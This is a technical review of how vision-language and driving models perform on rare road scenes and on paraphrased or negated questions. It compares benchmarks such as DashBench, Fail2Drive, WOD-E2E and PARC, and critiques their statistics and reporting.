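A situation can be rare on the road, rare in a model's training data, or both. In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) measured rarity on the road using driving logs from Waymo, the robotaxi company. They ran automatic filters over 6,391,012 miles of driving and kept 6,888 miles. Human reviewers then threw out about 70% of these, leaving roughly 0.03% of the total, or one mile in 3,000. This share includes everything they counted as long-tail, from furniture in the lane to cars cutting in, so any single kind of event is much rarer.

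Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, define rarity by the training data instead. "Corner case" is the usual engineering term for a rare or difficult situation. If x is what the sensor records, y is its correct label and D is the training data, a new example is a corner case when

P_D(x, y) ≈ 0

A semantic corner case has a label that is missing from the training data, P_D(y) ≈ 0. It usually affects one part of the image, while the image as a whole looks ordinary. A covariate corner case has a familiar label, P_D(y) > 0, but the whole image looks unlike the training images, P_D(x) ≈ 0. This distinction helps to separate four situations that papers often group together as long-tail:

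| Situation | Example | Semantic or covariate |
|---|---|---|
| Rare object | An unfamiliar animal in the lane | Semantic |
| Rare combination of familiar objects | Trucks standing across every lane | Either, depending on the model |
| Rare appearance | Fog, for a model trained in clear weather | Covariate |
| Dangerous but common event | A pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car | Neither, if the training data includes it |

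The second row depends on what the model has learned. A sofa on the motorway is nothing new to the perception of a model that recognises sofas in any setting, but it may be as unfamiliar as an unknown object to one that has learned to associate sofas with living rooms.

The difficulty in the last row is reacting quickly enough, not recognising something new. Schmidt and colleagues complain that older lists of corner cases mix up these two difficulties. One such list counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although BMW and Daimler sell self-driving systems that work only in traffic jams.

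Under this definition, a situation stops being a corner case once the training data includes enough examples of it. The definition is hard to apply to a VLM, because few people outside the company that built the model know what its training data contains.

### Rare for whom?

Driving data and web data have very different gaps. Floods, escaped cows and overturned trucks take up almost no driving time, but people photograph and write about them, so a VLM's training data may include thousands of examples before any driving logs are added.

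Road accidents and construction zones are uncommon on most real journeys, but they are standard scenarios in the CARLA simulator. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2026) point out in *Fail2Drive* that researchers typically train a model on the same CARLA scenarios they later use to test it. A model could therefore score well by memorizing those scenarios.

Their own benchmark bans training on its scenarios but allows pretraining on web data, because nobody could trace everything a large model was trained on. It therefore tests whether a model can use general knowledge in a driving situation new to it.

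### No ordinary twin

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions about ordinary scenes correctly and 60% about rare ones. The 20-point gap has two possible sources:

observed gap = effect of rarity + difference in difficulty

A question about a truck shedding its load at night may require following several moving objects in the dark, which would be hard even for a model trained on thousands of such clips. Without a matching ordinary scene for comparison, we can't tell how much of a low score is due to the scene's rarity and how much to its difficulty.

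Of the benchmarks in this section, only Fail2Drive has a matched control. It pairs each unusual route with an ordinary one at the same place, with the same traffic. The lack of matched controls is less of a problem in tests of noise and fog, so the evidence on rare appearance is better than the evidence on rare objects and events.

Researchers could also keep the scene the same and change the training data, for example by training one model on data that includes animals on the road and another on data that doesn't. This would directly measure rarity in Schmidt and colleagues' sense, but it would be expensive with a model already trained on much of the web.

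### What video models miss and invent

*Evaluating Video LLMs' Understanding of Corner Cases in Autonomous Driving* (Manalu, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DashBench, a set of 1,709 dashcam clips in 88 categories. About half of the clips show collisions, and the rest show other hazards, such as a car on the wrong side of the road. Most of the clips come from MM-AU, a collection of accident videos, and 314 from RoadSocial, a collection of road videos from social media.

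The study tested 25 models that accept video. Each model received 16 frames per clip and five prompts, ranging from "What is dangerous in this sequence of frames?" to a plain request for a description. Another language model, DeepSeekV3, compared each free-text answer with a description that human annotators had checked, and accepted it only if it matched the cause, the road users responsible and the timing. Its verdicts agreed almost perfectly with those of human evaluators on a sample of answers.

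One prompt also asked for a true/false verdict on whether anything unusual or dangerous was happening. Some of the results were:

| Model | Average over five prompts | Best prompt | Answered "true" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 34.8% | 46.5% | 97.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 34.4% | 39.6% | 94.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 20.7% | 25.9% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 18.5% | 22.0% | 75.0% |
| InternVL3.5-241B | 16.1% | 19.3% | 76.4% |
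| LLaVA-OV-RS (trained on RoadSocial) | 10.0% | 14.9% | – |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 6.3% | 9.9% | 35.3% |
| Dolphins (trained on driving data) | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |

GPT-5 scored 97.8% on hazard detection in DashBench, but every clip contains a hazard, so a model that always answers "true" would score 100%. The prompt also includes a question about what unusual or dangerous event is happening, which suggests that there is one. The benchmark has no ordinary clips, so it can't measure how often GPT-5 raises a false alarm.

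With the same prompt, GPT-5 described the right event in 46.5% of clips, so about half of its correct verdicts came with a wrong or inadequate explanation.

All seven models trained on driving data did worse than the better general-purpose models. LLaVA-OV-RS averaged only 10.0%, even though it was trained on other videos from RoadSocial, one of the benchmark's sources.

Some of these scores may understate what the models can do. The open models were limited to 512 tokens per answer, which could have cut off a model that reasons at length before answering, such as GLM-4.1V-Thinking. Manalu and colleagues tested GPT-5, which dates from August 2025, but not newer models such as GPT-5.6 Sol, which did best on He and colleagues' videos of real-world bad weather.

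In several of the published examples, the model misses the hazard. In one clip, a motorbike rides straight towards the camera on the wrong side of the road. CrashChat, a model trained on crash videos, described an auto-rickshaw, pedestrians, power lines and the sky, but not the danger. Gemini-3-Flash missed another wrong-way motorbike and described a white car making an illegal U-turn that never took place.

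In a third clip, a motorbike hits a car door that has just opened. LLaVA-NeXT-Video reported a car running a red light instead. The prompt listed "a car running a red light" as an example of a corner case, so the model may have copied it.

Some wrong answers would matter more to a driver than others. InternVL3.5-241B described a cyclist suddenly crossing the road at night when the clip showed a pedestrian stepping into the lane. The judge marked this wrong, although braking is the right response to both. GLM-4.1V-Thinking described a car driving into the side of a tram as a near-collision, which is a worse mistake for a system that has to decide whether to stop.

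Missing frames explain little of the models' failure. Manalu and colleagues tested whether the models missed events because 16 frames spread over a whole clip showed too little of the event. They took 823 clips in which the event took up less than half the clip, and gave some of the models 16 frames from the event alone. GPT-5's average rose from 34.4% to 38.2%, and Qwen3-VL-8B's from 17.8% to 18.6%.

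### Nineteen clips per category

The 1,709 clips give a fairly precise overall score, with a 95% interval of at most ±2.4 points. Scores for individual kinds of event are another matter. There are about 19 clips per category on average, so for a model that gets half of them right, the interval is roughly

± 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 19.4) = ± 22 points

A score of 50% could reflect a true rate anywhere from 28% to 72%. Narrowing this range to ±5 points would take about 385 clips per category, or 34,000 across all 88 categories. The actual clips are unevenly distributed, with 105 in each of two categories and five or fewer in 29 others.

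Only very large differences between categories mean much. Qwen3-VL-8B, the one model with published results for each category, does have some:

| Category | Clips | Accuracy over five prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Flooded road | 3 | 86.7% |
| Animal hazard | 12 | 63.3% |
| Car out of control | 105 | 31.0% |
| Our car is overtaken by a car | 105 | 11.2% |
| Our car hits a car | 28 | 5.7% |
| Car drives against traffic | 36 | 1.7% |

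Three flooded roads are too few to support a firm conclusion. But the model noticed animals more reliably than wrong-way cars, and the gap is too large to be chance, even though the five answers about each clip are not independent. The model was better at noticing a rare object than a familiar object behaving strangely. An animal is visible in any frame, but to recognize a wrong-way car, the model must work out which direction the car is heading and which side of the road it belongs on.

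Being overtaken is a poor example of a corner case because it happens on most long drives, and a model that does not flag it as unusual may be right. This category makes up 6% of the benchmark, so the choice of clips accounts for a small part of the low average.

### Matched routes in Fail2Drive

A model that can describe a hazard may still fail to avoid it. Gerstenecker and colleagues used the Fail2Drive benchmark to test seven learned driving models in closed loop, meaning that the model drives in a simulator and its mistakes affect the situations it faces next. Fail2Drive has 100 pairs of short routes, averaging about 219 metres, with 17 new types of scenario.

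Some rare scenes contain a change that should not affect driving, such as a construction cone in the next lane. Others replace a pedestrian with an animal, or a familiar obstacle with a new one. The hardest require behaviour that is uncommon in the training data, such as waiting at a fully blocked road or driving slowly behind people walking in the lane.

The table shows the share of routes that each model completed successfully, averaged over three runs.

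| Driver | Ordinary routes | Unusual routes | Drop (points) | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 7.7 | 19.7% |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 8.7 | 24.0% |
| Orion (uses a language model) | 52.0% | 46.0% | 6.0 | 11.5% |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 14.0 | 19.8% |
| SimLingo (uses a VLM) | 79.3% | 55.0% | 24.3 | 30.6% |
| TransFuser++ (camera and laser) | 78.5% | 61.1% | 17.4 | 22.2% |
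| PlanT 2.0 (true object positions) | 85.0% | 58.0% | 27.0 | 31.8% |
| Rule-based expert (true object positions) | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.7 | 1.8% |

The paper reports drops in success rate relative to each model's starting rate. TCP, a simple camera-based network, fell 7.7 percentage points from 39.1%, a relative drop of 19.7%. HiP-AD had almost the same relative drop but lost nearly twice as many routes. The abstract gives an average relative drop of 22.8%, which is 15.0 percentage points.

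TCP's driving score, which multiplies the share of the route completed by penalties for traffic violations, fell only from 24.7 out of 100 on ordinary routes to 24.5 on unusual ones. This is a floor effect, because TCP drove so badly on ordinary routes that its score had little room to fall. The small drop therefore does not show that TCP was the most robust model in the test.

The driving score also seems to include penalties that don't affect the success rate. Otherwise 39.1% of routes would have scored 100, and the average would be at least 39.1 rather than 24.7.

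With only 100 pairs, the smaller drops are uncertain. If the ordinary and unusual routes were unrelated samples, the confidence intervals for TCP and Orion would be about ±13 or 14 points. Pairing and repeated runs should narrow them, but the published averages don't show by how much. SimLingo's 24.3-point drop is well beyond what chance would explain either way.

The expert, a hand-written program that reads the positions of all objects from the simulator, lost only 1.7 points on the unusual routes. This helps to rule out the explanation that these routes are simply harder to drive. It shows that a safe way through existed, although a camera-based model might not always have been able to detect it.

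The difference matters most in a scenario where a wall blocks the road. In four of five cases, the wall has a full-size picture of a road on it. The four strongest learned models all went from nearly perfect scores to zero. SimLingo adjusted its path to follow the road in the picture and identified a car there. A person watching the same video might also have been fooled, at least for a while.

On roads blocked by trucks, vans or hay bales, two models failed to plan a stop even though they had the information they needed, so better vision would not have helped them. PlanT 2.0 receives the true position of every object, yet its combined score on these routes fell by 69.5%. In one case, TransFuser++ correctly detected a vehicle across the road and still planned to drive at full speed.

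Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude from SimLingo's large drop that VLM pretraining alone does not necessarily help with new situations. That is a fair conclusion, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. Orion, which also uses a language model, had the smallest relative drop of the seven systems, but it differs from SimLingo in its cameras, training data and planner. SimLingo's VLM has only about one billion parameters, so a larger one might do better.

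### More language or less?

If driving vision-language-action (VLA) models apply common sense through written reasoning, they should drive better when they write before acting. Ling, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *BLUE* with SimLingo, which can plan a path with or without writing first. They ran it several times in both modes on each of the 220 routes in Bench2Drive, a CARLA benchmark.

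Of the 220 routes, writing clearly helped on 32 (14.5%), clearly did harm on 52 (23.6%) and made no clear difference on 136. The researchers then trained a very small network to decide, frame by frame, whether SimLingo should write. The success rate rose from 67.3% to 76.2%, and the time per frame fell from 1.4 seconds to 0.55. Decision networks trained for SimLingo and for another model each worked less well when swapped, so whether writing helps seems to depend on the model as much as on the scene.

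Gao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *SteerVLA*, went the other way and added more language. In their system, one VLM describes the scene and writes a detailed driving instruction, such as accelerating cautiously while moving slightly left. A second model, based on SimLingo, turns the instruction into a path. They evaluated it on all of Bench2Drive and on 80 routes that they considered long-tail:

| Driving score | SimLingo | SteerVLA | Gain |
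|---|---|---|---|
| All 220 routes | 85.94 | 90.71 | 4.77 |
| 80 long-tail routes | 83.87 | 91.91 | 8.04 |
| Other 140 routes (calculated) | 87.1 | 90.0 | 2.9 |

SteerVLA's gain on the long-tail routes was almost three times its gain on the rest, as expected from the common-sense argument. But nearly all of the long-tail gain came from 25 routes: ten with construction zones, ten with traffic accidents and five with blocked intersections. On the ten routes with jaywalking pedestrians, SteerVLA did slightly worse than SimLingo.

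These scenarios were also probably not new to either model, because both trained on CARLA driving data made for this kind of test. By Schmidt and colleagues' definitions, most of them are probably risky situations that the training data already covered. The results show that detailed instructions help with difficult manoeuvres, but not that the model can work out what to do in a new situation.

Gao and colleagues raised the overall driving score to 90.71 by adding language to every frame, while Ling and colleagues raised it to 90.58 by removing language from most frames. These results are hard to reconcile if language itself improves the driving. Each paper changed more than the amount of text, and perhaps good instructions help while SimLingo's usual ones often don't.

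SteerVLA also takes 2.5 seconds to respond. The simulator can wait, but a real car at 50 km/h would travel 35 metres in that time. Gao and colleagues report that the system recovers poorly from its own mistakes, such as changing lanes too early, probably because its training data consists mostly of good driving.

### Rare scenes from real roads

Unlike the simulator, WOD-E2E uses real driving footage, with 4,021 segments of 20 seconds each, recorded by eight cameras. The segments fall into 11 groups, including pedestrians, special vehicles and debris. But the dataset does not pair its rare scenes with matching ordinary ones, and it supports only open-loop tests, which score a planned path without letting the car follow it.

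The usual open-loop measure is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the planned positions and the recorded ones. It works badly for emergencies. If a scooter fell over ahead and the recorded driver swerved left, a plan to brake in a straight line counts as an error even if it would have been just as safe.

Xu and colleagues therefore had expert raters score three possible five-second paths for each test moment from 0 to 10. A model's Rater Feedback Score depends on how closely its path matches the ones the raters preferred. The score allows more than one good answer, but it still doesn't measure what would have happened if the car had followed the model's path.

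In *AnchorReasoning*, Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) labeled up to five elements in each frame of these recordings, choosing elements that matter to the driver's decision. The labels cover what each element is, where it is, what it is doing and what it will probably do next. The researchers trained eight models with these labels on 2,037 segments and tested them on 456 frames from other segments.

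After training, the models correctly identified an element's type in 90% to 98% of cases once they had located it. They were much worse at identifying its current state and its intention, meaning its likely next move. Seven of the eight models had recall between 42% and 48% on both, while Alpamayo-1.5-10B reached 71% for state and 58% for intention.

The same pattern appeared in DashBench, where Qwen3-VL-8B noticed animals more often than wrong-way cars. The task here was difficult partly because the models saw only a single moment.

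The labels improved the planned paths as well. For comparison, Bao and colleagues used versions of the same models trained only on the original WOD-E2E data. For three models, they also trained a version with the same kind of written reasoning but without marking where things are in the image:

| Rater score (out of 10) | Original data only | With reasoning | With reasoning and locations |
|---|---|---|---|
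| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 6.66 | 7.10 | 7.81 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.37 | 7.44 | 7.54 |
| Cosmos-Reason2-2B | 5.21 | 7.35 | 7.56 |

Marking locations added 0.7 points for Alpamayo, but only 0.1 and 0.2 for the others. The two general models gained a lot mostly because their paths were so poor without the labels. Cosmos-Reason2-2B's average displacement error was 28 metres after training on the original data alone and 3 metres with the added labels. The abstract gives an average gain in rater score of 1.66, but the results table gives 1.60, and the eight models' individual scores support the smaller figure.

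Both versions of each model had trained on WOD-E2E, so the improvement comes from the added labels, not from additional rare scenes. The training and test scenes also come from the same 11 groups, so the results provide little evidence of how a model would handle a kind of situation missing from its training.

### The case for common sense

The strongest argument for using VLMs in rare situations starts from the limits of driving data. If all long-tail situations fill one mile in 3,000, no fleet will record every variety often enough for a network to learn it by imitation. A model that has already learned what cows, floods and fallen ladders are, and how people behave around them, only needs to connect this knowledge to driving. Gao and colleagues describe a car ahead moving into the oncoming lane to pass an accident. A person infers that both directions are now sharing the lane, and a VLM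 could do the same without having seen that particular accident.

Some of the results fit this argument. On DashBench, GPT-5, a broadly trained model, averaged more than three times the score of the best specialised driving model. Qwen3-VL-8B recognised most of the animal hazards without any driving-specific training. The failures in Fail2Drive come from models that researchers had adapted to a simulator, a process that can erase some of what a VLM learned earlier. Gao and colleagues kept the reasoning model separate from the path planner partly to avoid this loss.

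But this knowledge makes a car safer only if the model notices the object, understands what it is doing, chooses the right response and plans a path that carries it out. The evidence is fairly good for the first step and weaker for the second, where GPT-5 described fewer than half of the events correctly even with its best prompt. On the last two steps, SimLingo completed almost a third fewer routes successfully in unfamiliar situations, the largest drop of any model that drove from sensor data.

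These results support using VLMs to recognise unusual objects and to help label rare recordings for training, but not yet relying on web knowledge in place of that training. None of the experiments compares the same driving model with and without web pretraining on matched rare and ordinary routes, so the size of any benefit from web pretraining is unknown.

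## Paraphrased and negated questions

Paraphrasing or negating a question changes only its wording, whereas damaged images and rare scenes change what the camera records. Tests with reworded questions depend on the paraphrase keeping the original meaning and the negation reversing it, which is harder to ensure than it may seem.

### What counts as the same question

Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *PSF-Med*, a test of medical models on chest X-rays, use a strict rule. They keep a paraphrase only if it would have the same yes/no answer as the original for every possible X-ray. If a(q, I) is the correct answer to question q about image I, then a rewording q′ is a valid paraphrase when

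a(q, I) = a(q′, I) for every image I

and a valid negation when

a(q, I) ≠ a(q′, I) for every image I

It isn't enough for the two answers to match on the images in the test. Take "Must the driver stop?" and "Should the driver slow down?":

| Scene | Must the driver stop? | Should the driver slow down? |
|---|---|---|
| Approaching a red light | Yes | Yes |
| Empty dry road, sensible speed | No | No |
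| Taking a bend too fast in heavy rain | No | Yes |

These two questions would look like perfect paraphrases in a dataset with only red lights and empty roads. On the wet bend, their correct answers differ, so a model that answers both correctly would look inconsistent.

Adding "not" to a question doesn't always reverse its answer. "Must the driver not stop?" means "Is stopping forbidden?" On an ordinary street where stopping is allowed but unnecessary, the answer to both this question and "Must the driver stop?" is no. The opposite of "Must the driver stop?" is "May the driver carry on without stopping?"

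Sadanandan and Behzadan used the language model GPT-5-mini to apply their rule to every pair of questions. It rejected 93.3% of the candidates that used negation. A second model gave the same result on 458 of 500 pairs. Some of the pairs that passed still look doubtful. Changing "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?" counted as a paraphrase, and changes of this kind altered 25% to 35% of answers, compared with 6% to 8% for swapping in a synonym. A faint red glow in fog is a sign of a car even if no car is visible, so some of those changed answers may be reasonable replies to a slightly different question.

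### From rephrasing to reversal

*Cycle-Consistency for Robust Visual Question Answering* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced VQA-Rephrasings, the first large test of this kind. People wrote three rephrasings of each of 40,504 questions about everyday photographs. They saw each question with its correct answer, and their rephrasings had to keep that answer correct. Other people then checked the 121,512 rephrasings and sent back 1,320, about 1%, for rewriting because they were ungrammatical or could plausibly have a different answer.

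The researchers scored models with a consensus score. If a model answers m of n wordings correctly, then

CS(k) = number of ways to choose k of the m correct wordings / number of ways to choose k of all n

If a model answers three of four wordings correctly, CS(1) is 75%, CS(2) is 3/6 or 50%, CS(3) is 1/4 or 25%, and CS(4) is zero. MUTAN, which predates VLMs, scored 59.1% on the original questions and 46.9% on the rephrasings, and got all four wordings right for only 32.8% of questions. That 32.8% doesn't measure only sensitivity to wording, because CS(4) also lowers the score of a model that gets some answers right by guessing, as does the every-round rule that Chang and colleagues used for shuffled options.

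VQA-Rephrasings has no questions with reversed meanings, so a model could do well on it by reacting to a few keywords. Schmalfuss, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *PARC*, added the reversals. They tested 22 VLMs on seven general datasets, six of which ask the model to compare two pictures. They defined consistency separately for the two kinds of change, where M(q) is the model's answer:

rewording: consistent if M(q) = M(q′)

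change of meaning: consistent if M(q) ≠ M(q′)

A model that always gives the same answer gets full marks on paraphrased questions and none on negated ones. The scores below are averages over all the models, rescaled so that random answers score 0 and perfect consistency scores 1.

| Change to "Which animal has longer fur?" | Should the answer change? | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| State which animal has longer fur. | No | 0.78 |
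| Which fur is longer? | No | 0.73 |
| In the presented picture, which animal has longer fur? | No | 0.63 |
| Which animal has not longer fur? | Yes | 0.35 |
| Which animal has less long fur? | Yes | 0.24 |
| Which animal has shorter fur? | Yes | 0.09 |

With two options, a score of 0.78 means that 89% of answers were consistent, and 0.09 means about 55%. Some of the reversed questions are in clumsy English, which might have confused the models, but "shorter fur" is natural English and had the worst score. On a dataset about depth, replacing a word with its opposite gave a score of −0.34, which means the models changed their answers in only a third of cases when they should have changed them every time.

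Schmalfuss and colleagues also noticed that negation can make a test easier to guess. A question with three options and one correct answer has two correct answers once negated. On one such dataset, the models seemed more accurate on negated questions, but they were less accurate once the researchers corrected for guessing.

### Six models and 26,788 driving questions

Gangisetty and colleagues applied both kinds of rewording to driving questions. Their benchmark has 26,788 yes/no items and 520 images. For the weather task, they chose 108 images from BDD100K and made 72 edited versions by adding fog, rain or snow to the 24 clear daytime scenes among them. Another 140 BDD100K images show junctions, and they used 200 front-camera images from nuScenes to test spatial reasoning, prediction and planning.

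Code derives every correct answer from the datasets' existing labels, so nobody had to answer the questions by hand. The main paper doesn't describe a comparable check on the reworded questions. If one paraphrase in ten changed the correct answer, a model that answered every question correctly would give the same answer to the original and the paraphrase only 90% of the time.

The researchers took each model's most likely next word, so repeating a question should give the same answer, and any change in the answer comes from the wording or the image. Every question has a blank-image version. The main paper refers to strong performance without images, but its tables include only scores with images, so they don't show how much the images helped.

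On the weather task, the results were:

| Model | Accuracy | When the answer is yes | When the answer is no | Paraphrase consistency | Accuracy on negated questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV 8B | 78.3% | 74.5% | 81.5% | 80.0% | 44.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 76.2% | 72.8% | 79.0% | 86.8% | 73.4% |
| InternVL3 8B | 75.8% | 85.8% | 67.4% | 87.1% | 52.2% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 66.7% | 67.8% | 65.8% | 80.9% | 48.6% |
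| SmolVLM 2.2B | 66.7% | 43.8% | 85.8% | 78.5% | 43.2% |
| Moondream 2B | 60.1% | 76.0% | 46.5% | 80.0% | 36.6% |

LLaVA-OV was the most accurate model on the ordinary questions but one of the worst on the negated ones. Choosing a model only by accuracy on the ordinary questions would have favored it over Qwen2.5-VL, which was only 2.1 points behind and handled negation far better.

### Is the paraphrase consistency high?

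The abstract describes the models as having "high paraphrase consistency". Their consistency was high on the weather task but only 55.3% to 61.1% on the nuScenes questions. Those scores are either poor or mediocre, depending on how the researchers calculated consistency. They define their measures in supplementary material, not in the main paper.

It can't be accuracy on the paraphrased questions that earned Moondream its 80.0% on the weather task, unless rewording somehow raised the model's accuracy by 20 points. The text treats the figure as a measure of stability, which leaves at least two possibilities. It could be the share of paraphrases that get the same answer as the original, or the share of questions for which all three wordings get the same answer. If a model says yes with probability y, whatever the question, the agreement expected by chance is

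two wordings: y² + (1 − y)²

three wordings: y³ + (1 − y)³

For a coin toss, these are 50% and 25%. A model that leans towards one answer agrees with itself more often. The published accuracies make it possible to estimate how often each model said yes on nuScenes, and therefore how much agreement its lean alone would produce:

| Model | Published consistency | Chance, two wordings | Chance, three wordings |
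|---|---|---|---|
| Moondream 2B | 61.1% | 78% | 67% |
| InternVL3 8B | 57.9% | 53% | 30% |
| LLaVA-OV 8B | 57.8% | 55% | 32% |
| PaliGemma 3B | 57.6% | 57% | 35% |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 56.2% | 65% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 55.3% | 66% | 49% |

If the measure compares two wordings, three of the six models were less consistent than random answers with the same proportion of yeses would be. That could happen if the paraphrases changed how often a model says yes, but it would be odd in so many models. The three-wording definition fits better, although Moondream is still below chance, possibly because its many unclear replies were counted as disagreements.

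On either definition, "high" accurately describes the weather results but not the nuScenes ones. Chance agreement on the weather task is 50% to 60% for two wordings and 25% to 40% for three, and every model scores well above it. The nuScenes scores are close to chance on one definition and moderately above it on the other. Gangisetty and colleagues call them moderate when they discuss that dataset, but omit this qualification from the abstract and conclusions.

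The comments in the nuScenes results table are also unreliable. One lists InternVL3's 57.9% as the best paraphrase score, although Moondream scored 61.1%. LLaVA-OV's 57.8% is described as "moderate stability", but PaliGemma's nearly equal 57.6% is described as "low".

It is unclear why consistency was so much lower on nuScenes. Many nuScenes questions are about whether something is to the left, to the right or ahead, and perhaps small changes of wording matter more in such questions. The paraphrases might also be less exact.

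### Leaning towards yes, and missing the "not"

Moondream correctly answered 76.0% of the weather questions whose answer is yes and 46.5% of those whose answer is no. Gangisetty and colleagues call this difference, 29.5 points, the affirmation gap. SmolVLM had a gap of −42.0 points, so it was strongly biased towards answering no. PaliGemma had the same accuracy as SmolVLM, 66.7%, but a gap of only 2.0 points.

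These leans vary between sets of questions. On the junction questions, SmolVLM's gap shrank to −3.2 points, InternVL3's went from +18.4 to −2.5, and Moondream's grew to +39.5. The paper doesn't explain these shifts, which presumably depend on what the questions are about.

A lean does the most damage when one answer is much more common than the other. If p is the share of questions whose correct answer is yes, then

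accuracy = p × (accuracy when yes) + (1 − p) × (accuracy when no)

On nuScenes, the published scores imply that p is about 25%. Moondream got 92.3% of the yes questions and 14.2% of the no questions right, so the formula gives an overall score of about 34%, close to the published 36.2%. Random guessing would have scored 50%, and always answering no would have scored about 75%. Only Qwen2.5-VL, at 78.8%, did better than that. The other five models scored between 36.2% and 72.1%, but readers need p to see that always answering no would beat them.

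The same effect probably explains why Moondream scored only 36.6% on clear daytime scenes. Without fog or rain, the driver rarely needs headlights or extra caution, so most correct answers are likely to be "no". All six models did better on night scenes than on clear ones, and the researchers suggest that "yes" is more often the right answer at night. That would explain Moondream's improvement, but SmolVLM also improved, from 69.4% to 79.6%, despite its strong lean towards "no".

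A bias towards yes or no cannot by itself explain the lowest scores on negated questions. The correct answer is yes for about 46% of the original weather questions. If negating a question always reverses its answer, a model that always said yes to the negated questions would score about 54%, and one that always said no would score about 46%. Moondream, SmolVLM and LLaVA-OV all scored below both figures.

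To do so, a model has to give the wrong answer systematically, and the obvious way is to overlook the "not". A model that answers "Are headlights not required?" as if it had read "Are headlights required?" turns every correct answer into a mistake. Its accuracy on negated questions would be 100% minus its ordinary accuracy. So the better it understands the scene, the lower it scores. If the model overlooks the "not" in a share u of questions and otherwise performs as usual, then

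negated accuracy = (1 − u) × A + u × (1 − A)

where A is its ordinary accuracy. For LLaVA-OV, this gives u = 60%. For Qwen2.5-VL it gives only 5%, and for InternVL3 46%. Moondream's score is even lower than overlooking every "not" would predict (39.9%), so some other error must be adding to it. The estimates are rough, because a model may also find negated questions harder for other reasons, but they show that a score near 50% doesn't have to mean guessing. LLaVA-OV could be answering confidently, and about the wrong question, more than half of the time.

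Gangisetty and colleagues connect poor negation scores with affirmation bias, meaning a tendency to confirm whatever condition the question names. This differs from a tendency to answer "yes": SmolVLM leans towards "no" and still scored 43.2%. When the researchers asked four of the models to explain their answers, some explanations addressed the original question instead of the negated one. The researchers chose these cases because the models had failed, so the examples don't show how common the error is.

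Negation accuracy on nuScenes ranged from 40.6% (LLaVA-OV) to 56.8% (Qwen2.5-VL). If yes is now the correct answer to three quarters of the negated questions, a model that always says yes would score about 75%, far more than any of the six models. That includes Moondream, whose 54.0% is described as above chance in the results table. Qwen2.5-VL's 73.4% on the weather task shows that a 7-billion-parameter model can handle negation in some driving questions, though evidently not all.

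### When the weather changes and the question does not

Gangisetty and colleagues also kept the question the same and changed the weather in the picture. They counted how often the model's answer for the edited scene differed from its answer for the clear one:

| Model | All edits | Fog | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma 3B | 39.3% | 39.6% | 43.1% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 34.2% | 38.1% | 42.0% | 23.4% |
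| LLaVA-OV 8B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 36.3% | 32.0% |
| SmolVLM 2.2B | 28.1% | 32.2% | 29.0% | 26.6% |
| InternVL3 8B | 27.9% | 30.9% | 31.5% | 28.8% |
| Moondream 2B | 13.4% | 16.7% | 16.0% | 11.6% |

InternVL3's overall figure is lower than each of its three component figures, which is impossible for an ordinary average, so either one of the numbers is wrong or the overall figure includes something else. The accompanying comments also describe Qwen2.5-VL's response to fog as the strongest, but PaliGemma's was slightly stronger.

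The researchers treat a low rate as a sign that the model isn't using the image, which seems right for Moondream. Fog, rain and snow changed 13.4% of its answers, while rewording the question produced some disagreement in about 20%. If that figure covers two paraphrases together, each one changed between 10% and 20% of answers, roughly as many as the weather did.

A high rate of changed answers is harder to interpret, because fog should change some answers, such as those about headlights, but not others. If the correct answer changed for 30% of the questions, a perfect model would change 30% of its answers. A model that chose at random between two answers would change 50%, more than any of the six models did. PaliGemma changed its answers most often, but its overall accuracy was almost 12 points lower than LLaVA-OV's.

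The two rules in PARC would solve this. The score should be the share of answers that change when the correct answer depends on the weather, and the share that stay the same for all other questions. The benchmark's code already derives many answers from weather labels, so it could presumably sort the questions this way, but the published rates mix the two groups.

The sample is also small. All the edits start from the same 24 clear scenes, so differences of a few points between models could easily depend on which scenes the researchers picked. The snow comes from an image generator that redraws the picture, so it might also alter a distant car or a sign. Any such changes didn't make much difference, since snow still had the smallest effect on average (26.4%, against 32.5% for fog and 33.0% for rain).

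### The same accuracy with different answers

The main paper doesn't report how much accuracy the models lost on the paraphrases. Outside driving, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured both accuracy and changed answers in *What Language Adds, and at What Cost*. They gave four models multiple-choice questions about microscope slides of tissue. Paraphrasing the questions, with the slide, options and correct answer unchanged, caused no detectable change in accuracy for any model, but it changed 8% to 23% of the answers.

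As with fog, changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the average. If two valid wordings of a yes/no question get different answers, exactly one answer is wrong. So if rewording changes 20% of a model's yes/no answers but not its accuracy, 10% of answers went from right to wrong and 10% from wrong to right. The average accuracy over the two wordings also can't be higher than 90%, and a carmaker could calculate this limit without labelling any images.

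Zhang and colleagues found that the framing of a question could matter as much as its wording. Changing the introductory sentence changed a quarter of the answers from SlideChat, a pathology model, even though it was the most stable of the four models. Adding a line that gave Qwen3-VL a persona measurably changed its accuracy. A car's software would normally use one fixed introduction, so this is less of a danger on the road than in a chat with a passenger. But two research teams can get different answers from the same model and questions if they introduce the questions differently.

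The slides probably contribute little to SlideChat's stability. In a separate experiment, SlideChat answered 74.82% of the questions correctly with the slide and 74.41% without it. The language model it was built on scored 43.52% without the slide, so SlideChat seems to have learned in training which answers usually go with which questions.

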